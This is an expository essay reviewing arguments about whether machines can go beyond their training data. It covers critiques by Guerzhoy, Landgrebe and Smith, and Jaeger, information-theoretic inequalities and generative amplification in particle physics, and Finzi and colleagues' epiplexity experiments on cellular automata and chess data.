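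Guerzhoy objects that the theorem is stated for examples from the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof uses examples from an arbitrary distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method might work on human behaviour and fail on an arbitrary distribution, because human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For instance, people's chess moves mostly follow the rules of chess. The proof shows only that no method learns every distribution that can be sampled efficiently, which computer scientists had known in outline since the 1980s.

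To show that the proof must be wrong, he replaces "human behaviour" with "labelling the photographs in ImageNet", a large image collection. The proof doesn't use any fact about human behaviour, so it would equally show that no machine can feasibly learn to label these photographs, or even to tell dark images from bright ones. A neural network successfully learned to label the ImageNet photographs in 2012.

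One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones designed to be unlearnable, such as those used in encryption. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and would need pen and paper. Learning becomes easier if the data includes the written steps, and the problem becomes artificial if someone removes them. Nobody expects a learner to predict messages encrypted with a secret key it has never seen. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias. No learner is best on every problem, but a suitable bias can determine whether a learner succeeds on a particular one, as it did with images.

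Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. Learning human-like behaviour may be intractable for some other reason, or nobody may find the right inductive bias. Even a sound version of the theorem wouldn't support step 5, because it would show that machines fall short of the human behaviour in their training data, whereas step 5 is about whether they can go beyond it.

### Brains as systems that mathematics can't model

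Landgrebe and Smith defend a form of strict materialism. A computer runs algorithms, which implement mathematical models. A brain in its surroundings is what they call a *complex system*, one that keeps evolving, is far from equilibrium, and has no stable set of possible states. They argue that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so no program will ever reproduce what a brain does.

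The more formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is *ergodic* if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith give a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a person's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of gamblers grows by 5 per cent per round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5 per cent per round. After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with £100 would have an expected wealth of about £13,000, while the typical one would have 52 pence.

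A machine learning model's low error on its training data is evidence of low error on new data only if both sets of data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the data a model is used on will always have a different distribution from its training data, and low training error does not guarantee low error in use.

A learner without a guarantee may still succeed, so the lack of a guarantee is not enough to show that no machine will ever have general intelligence. The gamble is non-ergodic, but a few lines of code can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith accept this but say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems.

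They also reject the reply that a computer could simulate a brain particle by particle. They argue that a simulation would need the equations and the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could obtain, but they don't claim that the brain's dynamics are uncomputable. Even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain, without predicting an open environment.

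Landgrebe and Smith are probably right that nobody will measure a brain in that much detail. But a machine may not need a model of a brain to do what brains do. Chess programs beat every human player without modelling how any human thinks. The argument also has trouble explaining the brain itself, which Landgrebe and Smith hold can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". If a physical system can do that, then the task either doesn't require an adequate mathematical model of the world or requires one that a brain can somehow acquire. Evolution produced the brain without anyone writing down its equations, so people's inability to write them down doesn't show that another process, such as training, couldn't produce something as capable.

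Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines won't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is false, because almost any long message someone types is absent from the training data, and language models routinely answer such messages. They presumably mean sequences of an unfamiliar kind, which makes the prediction more plausible but less precise.

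### Living things and algorithms

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger locates the difference in being alive. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, lists seven features of general intelligence. He thinks that only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning can take a formal shape. Algorithms can't have the other four, which are common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity and creating new ways of representing what one knows. He gives three reasons:

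- Living things make themselves. A cell's enzymes drive its metabolism, which produces more of the same enzymes. Staying alive is therefore a goal that nobody gave the cell, whereas an algorithm's goals come from people.
- Computers keep software apart from hardware, so that any program can run on any machine. In a cell, the genes code for the very molecules that read the genes.
- Algorithms exist in a "small world" where every problem has a definite starting point, goal and set of possible moves. Living things face a "large world" in which they first have to work out what the problem is. To do this with an algorithm, one would have to specify what is relevant, which is another problem of the same kind, and so on forever.

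Jaeger also denies that every physical process is a computation. A storm or a cell isn't an algorithm just because a simulation can approximate it. This seems right, but it matters less than it may appear because, unlike the rain in a simulated storm, the proofs produced by a simulated mathematician would be real.

Jaeger comes closest to the question of training data when he writes that the correlations a language model finds are "fully precoded in the data", though perhaps hidden from human observers. This is correct if "precoded in" means "determined by", but the factors of the 600-digit product are also determined by that product. Jaeger accepts that algorithms outperform people at long mathematical proofs, so he isn't arguing that they can't produce results nobody had before. If a machine proves a conjecture someone gave it, the proof is no less valid because the machine didn't choose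 the goal.

Jaeger's argument about relevance is harder to answer, but his own example weakens it. He writes that a bacterium can tell food from poison because it evolved mechanisms for doing so. Such a mechanism could be quite simple, and a program that steers a robot towards one chemical and away from another does much the same. If an evolved mechanism counts as solving the problem of relevance, it's unclear why a trained one shouldn't. Jaeger would answer that nothing matters to the robot because it isn't alive. That may be true, but whether anything matters to the robot is a separate question from which outputs it can produce.

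Jaeger usually confines his conclusion to the present framework of AI research, within which he calls general intelligence "extremely unlikely". If it is ever created, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory. On that reading, the limit depends on the current framework. He also mentions a stronger claim by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, that any algorithmic simulation of an organism must be incomplete. That would be a fundamental limit on algorithms, but Jaeger doesn't argue for it in detail.

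### Applying the argument to brains

In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's view that computers can in principle do anything that brains can, because brains obey the laws of physics. She takes this to mean that nothing rules out an artificial system with the abilities of a human brain. She also argues that current AI lacks the agency and curiosity that creativity requires, so one can accept that machines could in principle match brains and still think that today's systems have serious limits.

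The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits, which makes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't specify them one by one, and growth, chance and experience have to determine the rest.

Steps 3 to 5 then imply that nothing a person says goes beyond their genes, experience, present situation and chance. Yet people have come up with ideas that nobody taught them, such as Einstein's theory of relativity. If those ideas went beyond the person's inputs, then a system can go beyond its inputs even if it is a function of them, and the argument fails for machines too. If they didn't, then a system that can't go beyond its inputs can still invent the theory of relativity, so the limit matters little.

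This reasoning requires only the claim that a limit which follows from being physical applies to every physical system. It doesn't depend on whether a computer can simulate a brain. Shanahan's claim is stronger and does require something like Deutsch's principle, which is why Landgrebe and Smith attack that principle. Their objections don't affect the weaker claim. But the weaker claim doesn't show that any existing AI system can do what people do, or that training on text is a good way to build one that can.

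### What might set brains apart

The most radical reply to this argument is that brains rely on non-computable physics. Penrose suspects that human understanding depends on a physical process that no Turing machine can simulate and that belongs to a still undeveloped theory of quantum gravity. If he is right, people can do things that no digital computer could do, whatever its training data or architecture. This is the one reply that would clearly make the limit fundamental, though only for digital computers, because engineers might build another kind of machine that uses the same process.

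There is no good evidence for such a process, and Bekenstein's limit makes it harder to see how one would help. A brain of 1.4 kilograms that fits within 10 centimetres of its centre can hold at most about 4 × 10⁴² bits. It therefore has finitely many distinguishable states, and can receive only finitely many distinguishable inputs over a lifetime. In principle, a program could read a table listing how likely the brain is to respond in each way to each input, to any desired accuracy. No one could build this table, which would be far larger than the observable universe. But if the reasoning is right, exotic physics would let brains do efficiently what computers could do only with impossibly large resources. Computers would then be limited by resources, even if no real machine could ever overcome that limit.

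Embodiment is a more practical difference. People act on the world and see what happens, while a language model that only reads text doesn't. This is a limitation of text-only models, but developers can connect a model to cameras, robots and laboratory equipment. That wouldn't be enough for Jaeger, because people would still have to design the sensors, while an organism grows its own. It isn't obvious why that should matter here, since a camera can still record an event that nobody expected.

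People may also have richer experience. By a common rough estimate, each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. A child of about four, awake for 16,000 hours so far, would have received around 10¹⁵ bits through the eyes alone. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at 17 bits each, contains about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this crude measure the child has received more data, though much of it is repetitive and the model has received far more words. Landgrebe and Smith add that much practical skill operates below consciousness, and that nobody could collect training data for it. They may be right about written data, but a robot could gather its own data by practising. A shortage of experience is therefore also a contingent limit.

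The remaining reply is that evolution had already trained the brain before birth. A newborn's brain is the product of billions of years of selection, while a network usually starts from random numbers. This could explain why children learn language from so much less text than a model needs, and it gives good reason to expect machines to be worse learners at first. It also fits Guerzhoy's point about inductive bias. But it doesn't make the limit fundamental. Evolution is a physical process that works by random variation and selection, and it produced brains without any examples to copy. A child inherits most of the results through 750 megabytes of DNA and the machinery of the egg cell that reads it. A developer could fit many times that much information into a starting design, though finding the right 750 megabytes might be extraordinarily difficult.

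## The theorems that say processing adds no information

The limits from physics and computability theory don't depend on what is in a system's training data. Some limits from information theory do, and people who defend step 4 with mathematics usually cite one of three such theorems. All three are true and have short proofs. The dispute is over whether a machine bound by them can still produce something people would call new.

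### Three inequalities

The *entropy* of a random variable X, written H(X), measures how unpredictable X is. An outcome with probability p has a value of log₂(1/p) bits, and H(X) is the average of these values, weighted by probability. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a roll of a fair die has about 2.58 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits.

The first theorem is that applying a fixed function f never raises entropy:

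H(f(X)) ≤ H(X)

If f maps each roll of the die to "odd" or "even", the entropy falls from 2.58 bits to 1 because f merges six outcomes into two. No function can split one outcome into several, because the same input always gives the same output.

The second theorem is about *mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable reveals, on average, about another. It is defined as I(X;W) = H(W) − H(W|X), where H(W|X) is the entropy W still has for someone who knows X. Let W be some fact about the world, X some data that depend on W, and Y anything that a program computes from X. The program may use random bits, as long as they have nothing to do with W. The *data processing inequality* is then:

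I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

The proof has two steps. Someone who has both X and Y knows no more about W than someone who has only X, since anyone with X could have run the program themselves. And someone who has only Y can't know more than someone who has both. So Y contains at most as much information about W as X does.

For example, suppose W is a fair coin toss and X is a witness's report of it, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The report contains 0.53 bits of information about the toss. If a second person relays the report and misstates it 10 per cent of the time, the relayed version is wrong 18 per cent of the time and contains only 0.32 bits. Someone who hears only the relayed version cannot recover the lost information.

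The third theorem doesn't involve probability. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program prints it. Most strings have no such program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard counting argument that there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At most one n-bit string in 1,024 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string.

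For any computable function f, the theorem is:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

The proof combines the shortest program for x, the shortest program for f, and an instruction that feeds the output of the first into the second. The combined program prints f(x), so the shortest program for f(x) can't be longer. The constant c is the length of that instruction, which is the same for every x.

### How critics apply them to AI

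In *Can AI Create its Own Information?* (Mind Matters, 2023), Holloway applies the entropy theorem directly to AI. He treats the dataset D, training T and generation G as fixed functions or random variables, and obtains H(G(T(D))) ≤ H(T(D)) ≤ H(D). He concludes that "AI never creates new information", whatever the dataset or algorithm, and that mathematics has refuted the singularity, which he describes as AI taking over from human creativity.

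Like step 2, the inequality leaves out the random bits used in sampling. Once the training set is fixed and known, H(D) is zero, but samples from a language model trained on it are still unpredictable, so their entropy is positive. Holloway could add the random bits to the right-hand side without weakening his argument much.

A more serious problem is that entropy doesn't measure knowledge. A machine that types random letters has a higher entropy per page than a physicist writing a textbook. Sorting a well-shuffled pack of cards reduces its entropy from about 226 bits to zero, but the sorted pack is no less useful. A system could lose entropy at every step and still produce a proof that nobody had before.

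Even as a limit on complexity, the training data rule out very little. By the third theorem, a model's output can't be much more complex than its code, initial parameters, data, prompt and random bits combined. A book of 100,000 words takes up about 5 million bits. Even if compression shrank a training set of 15 trillion tokens to a tenth of its size, it would still be about 5 million times larger than the book. So this limit can't explain why a model fails to write a particular book, however original the book is.

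*Entropic Limits of Iterative Computation in Generative AI* (Straňák, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies the data processing inequality to a series of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Each model's output can reveal no more about the original data than its predecessor's did. Straňák uses this to explain model collapse, the deterioration of models trained in this way. He predicts that each round loses roughly 18 to 33 per cent of the remaining information, but he reports no measurements.

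He then generalises this into an "AI Theorem" about any computing system that works step by step with finite precision and capacity and receives no outside information or corrective feedback. He claims that after enough steps, accumulated error must overwhelm whatever the system retained about its starting point. He calls this a conceptual principle, not a formal theorem, although he also describes the drift as "mathematically inevitable".

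The principle that processing loses information without corrective feedback doesn't follow from the data processing inequality, which has a "≤" rather than a "<" and so allows a step to lose nothing. Copying a file exactly is such a step, and computers do it all the time. They can do this because their circuits keep pulling each voltage back to a clean 0 or 1. If that counts as corrective feedback, the principle exempts every working computer, and if it doesn't, the principle is false. In either case, losing information about the starting point is different from producing nothing new.

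### A million tosses that never happened

The data processing inequality does rule out some gains in information. For example, synthetic coin tosses generated from a model can't add to what the real tosses showed about the coin's bias. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 100 times and gets 60 heads. The best-fitting model gives heads a probability of 0.60. A computer can use this model to produce a million synthetic tosses, and the share of heads among them will almost certainly be within 0.002 of 0.60.

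Anyone who mistook the synthetic tosses for real ones would think they knew the bias very precisely, but the 100 real tosses are compatible with anything from about 0.50 to 0.70. The real results are about 7.5 times as probable if the true bias is 0.60 as they are if the coin is fair, which is some evidence against a fair coin but not overwhelming. Adding the synthetic tosses doesn't change this ratio. The computer produced them from the number 0.60 alone, so given the 100 real results, they are equally probable whatever the true bias is. A million real tosses with 600,000 heads would have ruled out a fair coin beyond reasonable doubt.

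In the inequality, W is the bias, X is the 100 real tosses and Y is the million synthetic ones. The computer is a *closed system*, meaning it receives nothing from outside once its code, parameters and data are fixed. No closed system can extract more information about this coin than the 100 tosses contain, whatever program it runs.

### Synthetic collisions in particle physics

The same problem matters in practice to particle physicists, who test theories at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) by comparing recorded collisions with simulated ones. The simulations are slow, and a planned upgrade will require far more of them. A generative network trained on some simulated collisions, or "events", can produce similar ones much faster. This saves time only if the generated events are more useful for these comparisons than the events the network learned from.

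*GANplifying Event Samples* (2020) notes that, intuitively, a generative network should not hold more statistical power than its training sample, because it adds no knowledge of physics. The paper argues that it can, because it interpolates between events. Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar (2022) defend the intuitive view in *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics*, with a proof that follows the same steps as the one above. Suppose physicists simulate events with a top quark mass of 173 GeV (a unit of energy that they also use for mass), and the sample happens to fit 175 GeV about equally well. Any number of events generated by a network trained on that sample will have the same ambiguity. Matchev and colleagues add that if generated events could resolve the ambiguity, physicists could also train a network on real collisions and obtain more experimental data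 without running the collider.

They also ran a version of the coin example. They drew 100 numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, fitted a normal curve to them, and drew new numbers from the fitted curve. The error in the estimated mean levelled off at about 0.1, however many new numbers they drew. With numbers from the true distribution, the error kept falling, and 1,000 numbers bring it down to about 0.03.

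Later work measures the benefit with an *amplification factor*, G. It is the number of fresh events from the true distribution that would be as accurate as an unlimited supply of generated ones, divided by the number of training events. If G is above 1, the generated events are more accurate than the training set. Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2025) accept in *Forecasting Generative Amplification* that, from a purely frequentist point of view, G can't exceed 1 "without introducing additional assumptions", which come from the network's inductive bias.

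Their simplest example shows how much an assumption can improve an estimate. The events follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which the model estimates from 1,000 training events. When the true mean is 0, the fraction of events between 0 and 0.5 is 0.191. Estimating this fraction by counting the training events in that range gives a typical error of 0.012, while using the fitted curve gives 0.0015. Counting would need about 70,000 events to be as accurate, so G is about 70.

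For the mean, though, G is only 1, because the model's mean is the average of the training events. This agrees with Matchev and colleagues, and the data processing inequality holds in both cases. The extra precision about the fraction comes from knowing the shape of the curve. Anyone who knew the shape and had the 1,000 events could calculate the fraction without generating anything. Counting uses the events inefficiently, and Matchev and colleagues allow that generated events can improve an analysis that makes poor use of its data. *An information theoretic limit to data amplification* (2024) also concludes that amplification works without changing the information content.

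If the assumption were false and the real distribution had a different shape, the generated events would give a wrong answer that looked very precise.

In realistic problems the gains are much smaller. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) describes a network trained on 100 points whose output, however large, was worth fewer than 300. Bahl and colleagues tested three networks on simulated events that produce pairs of top quarks:

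| Events compared | Network | G |
|---|---|---|
| All events, no extra jets | Standard transformer | about 0.01 |
| All events, no extra jets | Two networks with the symmetries of special relativity built in | about 0.1 |
| Pair mass of 2 to 2.2 TeV, no extra jets | The better of those two | about 2 |
| Pair mass of 2 to 2.2 TeV, four extra jets | The same two | about 5 to 10, depending on the method |

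The training set for the first three rows had about 500,000 events. Over the whole range, unlimited output from the standard network was about as useful as 5,000 fresh events, which made it much less useful than the training set. The figures in the last row are less certain because there were too few test events to check them. The choice of method for estimating G also matters. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, review several methods and conclude that none works best for every application.

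*Calomplification* (2022) had already suggested that symmetries could be a source of amplification, and building in special relativity did help here. But physicists put that knowledge into the architecture, so the gain still comes from the inputs listed in the argument, namely the code and the data.

### A short program that prints everything

The third theorem limits the complexity of a program's whole output, but parts of that output can be much more complex than the program. For example, a program of about 50 characters, or 400 bits, can print every string of a million zeros and ones, one after another. No real computer would ever finish, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Nearly all of these strings have a complexity close to a million bits, yet the complete list is very simple because such a short program can print it.

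Picking out one string does take information. The strings are numbered from 0 to 2^1,000,000 − 1, so the number of a typical string takes about a million bits to write down, as many as the string itself. A million bits can encode 125,000 characters of text, so the list contains every article of that length that anyone could write, along with every variant that has a mistake in it. The list therefore doesn't help someone who can't tell which article is right.

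For some strings, a short rule can replace the number, such as "the first string that a proof checker accepts as a proof of this theorem". This rule describes the same exhaustive search that would eventually have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. It is only as long as the checker and the theorem together, so the proof it picks out has low Kolmogorov complexity, however long or ingenious that proof is. The third theorem therefore doesn't rule out a small program finding a proof that no mathematician has managed to find.

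Other strings have no such rule. The list includes the genome of a newly discovered virus with 500,000 letters, encoded at two bits per letter. Known genomes make some candidates more likely than others, but nothing in a closed system can determine which one is correct, so someone has to sequence the virus.

### Where the inequalities have nothing to add

For mathematical questions, the data processing inequality holds trivially. Let W be the truth value of Goldbach's conjecture. Information theory gives a mathematical statement a probability of 0 or 1, even if nobody knows which, so the entropy H(W) is zero. No data can have any mutual information with W, so the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0 whether a system outputs a correct proof or a blank page.

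Two randomly chosen 300-digit primes have an entropy of about 2,000 bits, which falls to almost nothing once their 600-digit product is known. A program that has the product can therefore print the factors without violating the inequality.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) are sceptical about AI. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, they argue that predicting text can't by itself lead a system to improve without limit. But they also say the data processing inequality can't settle such questions, because a theorem prover and a simple statistical model both obey it.

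One of their examples amounts to searching 1,024 closed boxes for a prize hidden in one of them. The contents of the boxes determine where the prize is, which is 10 bits of information. Someone who opens half of the boxes learns 5.5 bits on average, because they are equally likely to find the prize (10 bits) or to halve the number of places where it could be (1 bit). Opening all but one gives them the full 10 bits. They learn more on average by opening more boxes, up to that point, although the contents never change.

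AlphaZero learned to play chess and other games better than any human, using only the rules and games against itself. A short program containing the rules, the training procedure and a random seed could in principle reproduce its trained parameters, so those parameters have low Kolmogorov complexity. By this measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues consider this a defect of the measure and propose another, epiplexity, which depends on how much computing an observer can do.

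A closed system could design a better bridge than any in its data if the bridge's strength follows from known mechanics and measured properties of steel. If the design needs an alloy whose strength nobody has measured, the system can estimate that strength as well as its data allow, but more computation won't make the data more informative. An engineer who had the same data and couldn't take new measurements would face the same limit.

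## What a learner with limited computing time can gain from computation

None of the three inequalities depends on how long a computation takes, which is why AlphaZero seems to have learned almost nothing by such measures. Finzi and colleagues ask what changes if the observer has limited computing time. Some of the inequalities then fail, though what the observer gains isn't always useful.

### Structure and randomness under a time limit

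To describe a dataset in as few bits as possible, one can write a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and then specify the actual one, which takes log₂(1/p) bits if the program gave it probability p. A longer program is worth using if it saves more bits in specifying the dataset than it adds to the program's length.

Finzi and colleagues add a time limit, T. The program P must be able to calculate the probability of any dataset, and to draw a random dataset from the same distribution, within T steps. Of all the programs that can do this, P* is the one that minimises

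|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the datasets X that the source might produce. The two parts of this shortest description have separate names:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T, the *epiplexity*, is the amount of structure an observer with this time limit can learn from the data. H_T, the *time-bounded entropy*, is the amount of information in the data that remains unpredictable to that observer.

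Epiplexity is high only when the data have regularities that take a long program to describe, as English text does. A million fair coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have almost no time-bounded entropy or epiplexity.

In the factoring example, an observer with unlimited time can work out the two primes from their 600-digit product, so nothing about them is unpredictable. A program limited to published methods and existing computers can't recover them, so hundreds of bits remain unpredictable. If the program sees the primes first, it can quickly multiply them, so the product adds no unpredictability. Total time-bounded entropy therefore depends on the order in which the numbers appear, while total ordinary entropy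 is the same in either order.

### Randomness from a short seed

A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that no fast test can reliably tell apart from truly random ones. "Fast" here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on them. If G is one and U_k is a random seed, Finzi and colleagues prove that

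H_Poly(G(U_k)) − H_Poly(U_k) > n − k − nε(k) − c

where ε(k) is the tiny advantage that the best fast test has over guessing, and c is a constant. If a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the ordinary entropy of the output is still at most 256 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million.

In the proof, we suppose that some fast program predicts the generator's output noticeably better than treating all strings as equally likely does. That program must often give the generator's strings a probability well above 2⁻ⁿ. Only a small share of all n-bit strings can have such a high probability, because the probabilities add up to 1. Checking whether the program gives a string a high probability would therefore be a fast way to tell the generator's output from random bits, which is assumed to be impossible.

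The generator adds randomness but no structure. The program "all strings are equally likely" describes any n-bit data in about n bits, and the time-bounded entropy accounts for nearly all of those bits, so the epiplexity can't be much more than a constant. Holloway's inequality, H(f(X)) ≤ H(X), therefore fails for an observer with limited time, but this does little to support the view that AI can produce knowledge, because the observer can't learn anything from unpredictable bits.

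The result depends on requiring the program to calculate probabilities. If it only had to produce strings of this kind, it could run the generator on a new seed. To calculate the probability of a string it is given, it effectively has to search for the seed that produced the string, which is much harder.

### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Since nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues use neural networks to estimate epiplexity. They count the information a network takes in during training. Counting the bits in its parameters would greatly overstate what it has learned, because an untrained network has just as many.

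Imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's predictions, both of them train on that batch, and they repeat this with the next one. As the predictions improve, the messages get shorter. Their total length is the area under the training loss curve, and the receiver ends up with both the data and the trained network. Subtracting the bits that the final network would need to encode the same data leaves an estimate for the network alone:

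S ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)]

Here Z_i is the i-th batch, P_i is the network just before it trains on that batch, and P_M is the final network. The estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose the loss on four batches of 1,000 tokens is 8, 5, 4 and 4 bits per token, and the final network would need 4 bits per token for all of them. The first two batches then contribute 4,000 and 1,000 bits, so the estimate is 5,000 bits. The estimate is near zero for random data because the loss never falls, and low for very simple data because the loss falls almost immediately.

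Finzi and colleagues concede that this estimate is heuristic. The two quantities in the subtraction are only upper bounds on the true lengths, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A program of the estimated length also might not run within the time limit.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method, which Finzi and colleagues used for the experiments described below. A student network generates training examples from its own predictions, and a teacher network that is learning from real data selects which ones the student trains on. A record of these selections is enough to rebuild the student, and it is short because a selection takes few bits to record when the two networks' predictions are similar. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger than the estimate from this method, but the two tend to rank datasets in a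 similar order. Both methods search only among neural networks, so a very different kind of program might describe the same data more briefly.

Finzi and colleagues also derive a formula for the loss-curve estimate when computing power is unlimited. With their figures for language models, the formula gives about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, of learnable structure in a trillion tokens of text. For a trillion tokens of small images, it gives about 0.6 gigabytes. In both cases most of the data is unpredictable detail.

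### Three rules for a row of cells

An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change together at every step. A cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues gave networks a starting row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row after 48 steps. They then estimated the structure and randomness in 100 million tokens of these final rows for three of the rules.

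| Rule | When a cell becomes 1 | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Its left neighbour is 0 | Falls almost immediately | Low | Low |
| 30 | Either its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell and its right neighbour is, but not both | Doesn't fall | As high as possible | Almost none |
| 54 | Either the cell is 1, or at least one of its two neighbours is, but not both | Falls slowly and keeps falling | Medium | High |

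Under all three rules the starting row determines the final row, so an observer with unlimited time could always predict it. Rule 15 is easy to predict because after an even number of steps it has only shifted the row sideways. Rules 30 and 54 are almost the same program, since swapping the roles of the cell and its left neighbour turns one into the other. Yet Rule 30's output is effectively pure noise for these networks, while Rule 54's is a mixture of noise and structure.

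Under rule 54, small patterns called gliders move along the row and collide in regular ways. If a network has learned how fast they travel and what their collisions produce, it can predict much of the final row without working through every step. These regularities follow from the rule but take much longer to write down than the rule itself.

With enough computation, a network shouldn't need to know about gliders, because it could apply the rule repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues tested this over 64 steps of rule 54. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out 16 rows on the way, one for every four steps. With small computing budgets, the direct networks gave shorter descriptions of the data, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Writing out only 2, 4 or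 8 rows didn't help, probably because each jump was still too difficult. Finzi and colleagues say that the step-by-step networks had "likely" learned the rule itself. That is a reasonable inference from the measurements, but not a direct observation of what the networks were doing.

Epiplexity therefore depends on the learner's computing time as well as the data. Similarly, a short chess program that searches every continuation would play perfectly if it had enough time, whereas AlphaZero, which has limited time, uses a network with tens of millions of parameters. For natural data such as text, however, Finzi and colleagues expect more computation to reveal more structure. A simulation of the whole world from the laws of physics might be a shorter description, but nobody could run it.

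### Learning a step that the generator never takes

Finzi and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate data may do more than match the process that produced them, because predicting data is different from producing them. They illustrate this with AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a detective novel that names the murderer near the end. The author can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the name has to work out who the murderer is from the clues.

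In one experiment, a program makes up a table with a row for each of eight symbols, giving the probabilities of which symbol comes next. It then uses the table to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The network's input is the table with some rows missing, followed by the sequence, and it has to predict each symbol in the sequence from what came before.

When the current symbol's row is visible, the network can read the next symbol's probabilities from the table. If that row is missing, the network has to estimate them from what has followed the symbol so far. The generating program never estimates them because it has the whole table. The networks learned to read the table first and to estimate missing rows later, and their final loss matched the theoretical value for the two strategies combined. Epiplexity was highest when some but not all rows were missing, which is when a network needs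 both strategies.

A harder experiment used rule 30. The network saw a row of 32 cells with up to five of them hidden, and had to predict the row after four steps. With h cells hidden, the loss settled at h bits, the lowest value possible. The computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the network were trying all 2^h ways of filling in the hidden cells and discarding those that didn't fit. Epiplexity also rose with h.

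These results count against the view that training can only copy the generating process into the model. They don't show that a network can invent a method that is new to people, since estimating probabilities by counting is one of the oldest methods in statistics. The model also differs more from the source of its data here than it would with human writing, because the program in the experiment never infers anything. People who write text often do, and a model can learn some of their reasoning from the text.

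Finzi and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that the structure in a program's output can exceed the length of the program by any amount, even for an observer with more time than the program used.

### The same chess games in two orders

If order matters to an observer with limited time, rearranging a dataset could change what a network learns from it. Finzi and colleagues tested this with chess games from Lichess. One version of the data gave each game's moves followed by the final position of the pieces, while the other gave the final position first. A short program can convert either version into the other, so their Kolmogorov complexity is nearly the same.

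A network given the moves first can compute the final position by applying them in turn, but one given the position first has to infer which moves could have led to it. The position-first order had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, except at small computing budgets, where the two orders hardly differed.

They then trained 10-million-parameter networks of both kinds further on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples of each. The two kinds were about equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles, but the network that had seen the position first was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. So the network trained on the order that was harder to predict learned more that it could reuse on other tasks.

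Another possible explanation for at least part of the difference is that a network does better when a task is laid out like its training data. The judging task starts from a position, as does the training order that did better on it, while the puzzles start from a sequence of moves.

### What Finzi and colleagues prove, and later tests

The theorem about pseudorandom generators concerns randomness, and Finzi and colleagues prove much less about structure. They show that if certain cryptographic functions exist, then some n-bit data have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. This bound grows very slowly, since making the data a million times longer adds only about 20 to log₂ n. The proof is a counting argument, so it doesn't identify any such data.

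It also doesn't show that a short program can produce more structure than it contains. The function that generates the data in the proof includes a secret key much longer than the guaranteed epiplexity, so all the structure could come from the key. The evidence that simple rules can produce a lot of structure is experimental and depends on the estimates.

Finzi and colleagues also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular new task, because it measures how much structure a network has learned, not whether that structure is relevant. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) calls the link between epiplexity and performance on unfamiliar tasks "largely untested", although it shares two authors with the original paper.

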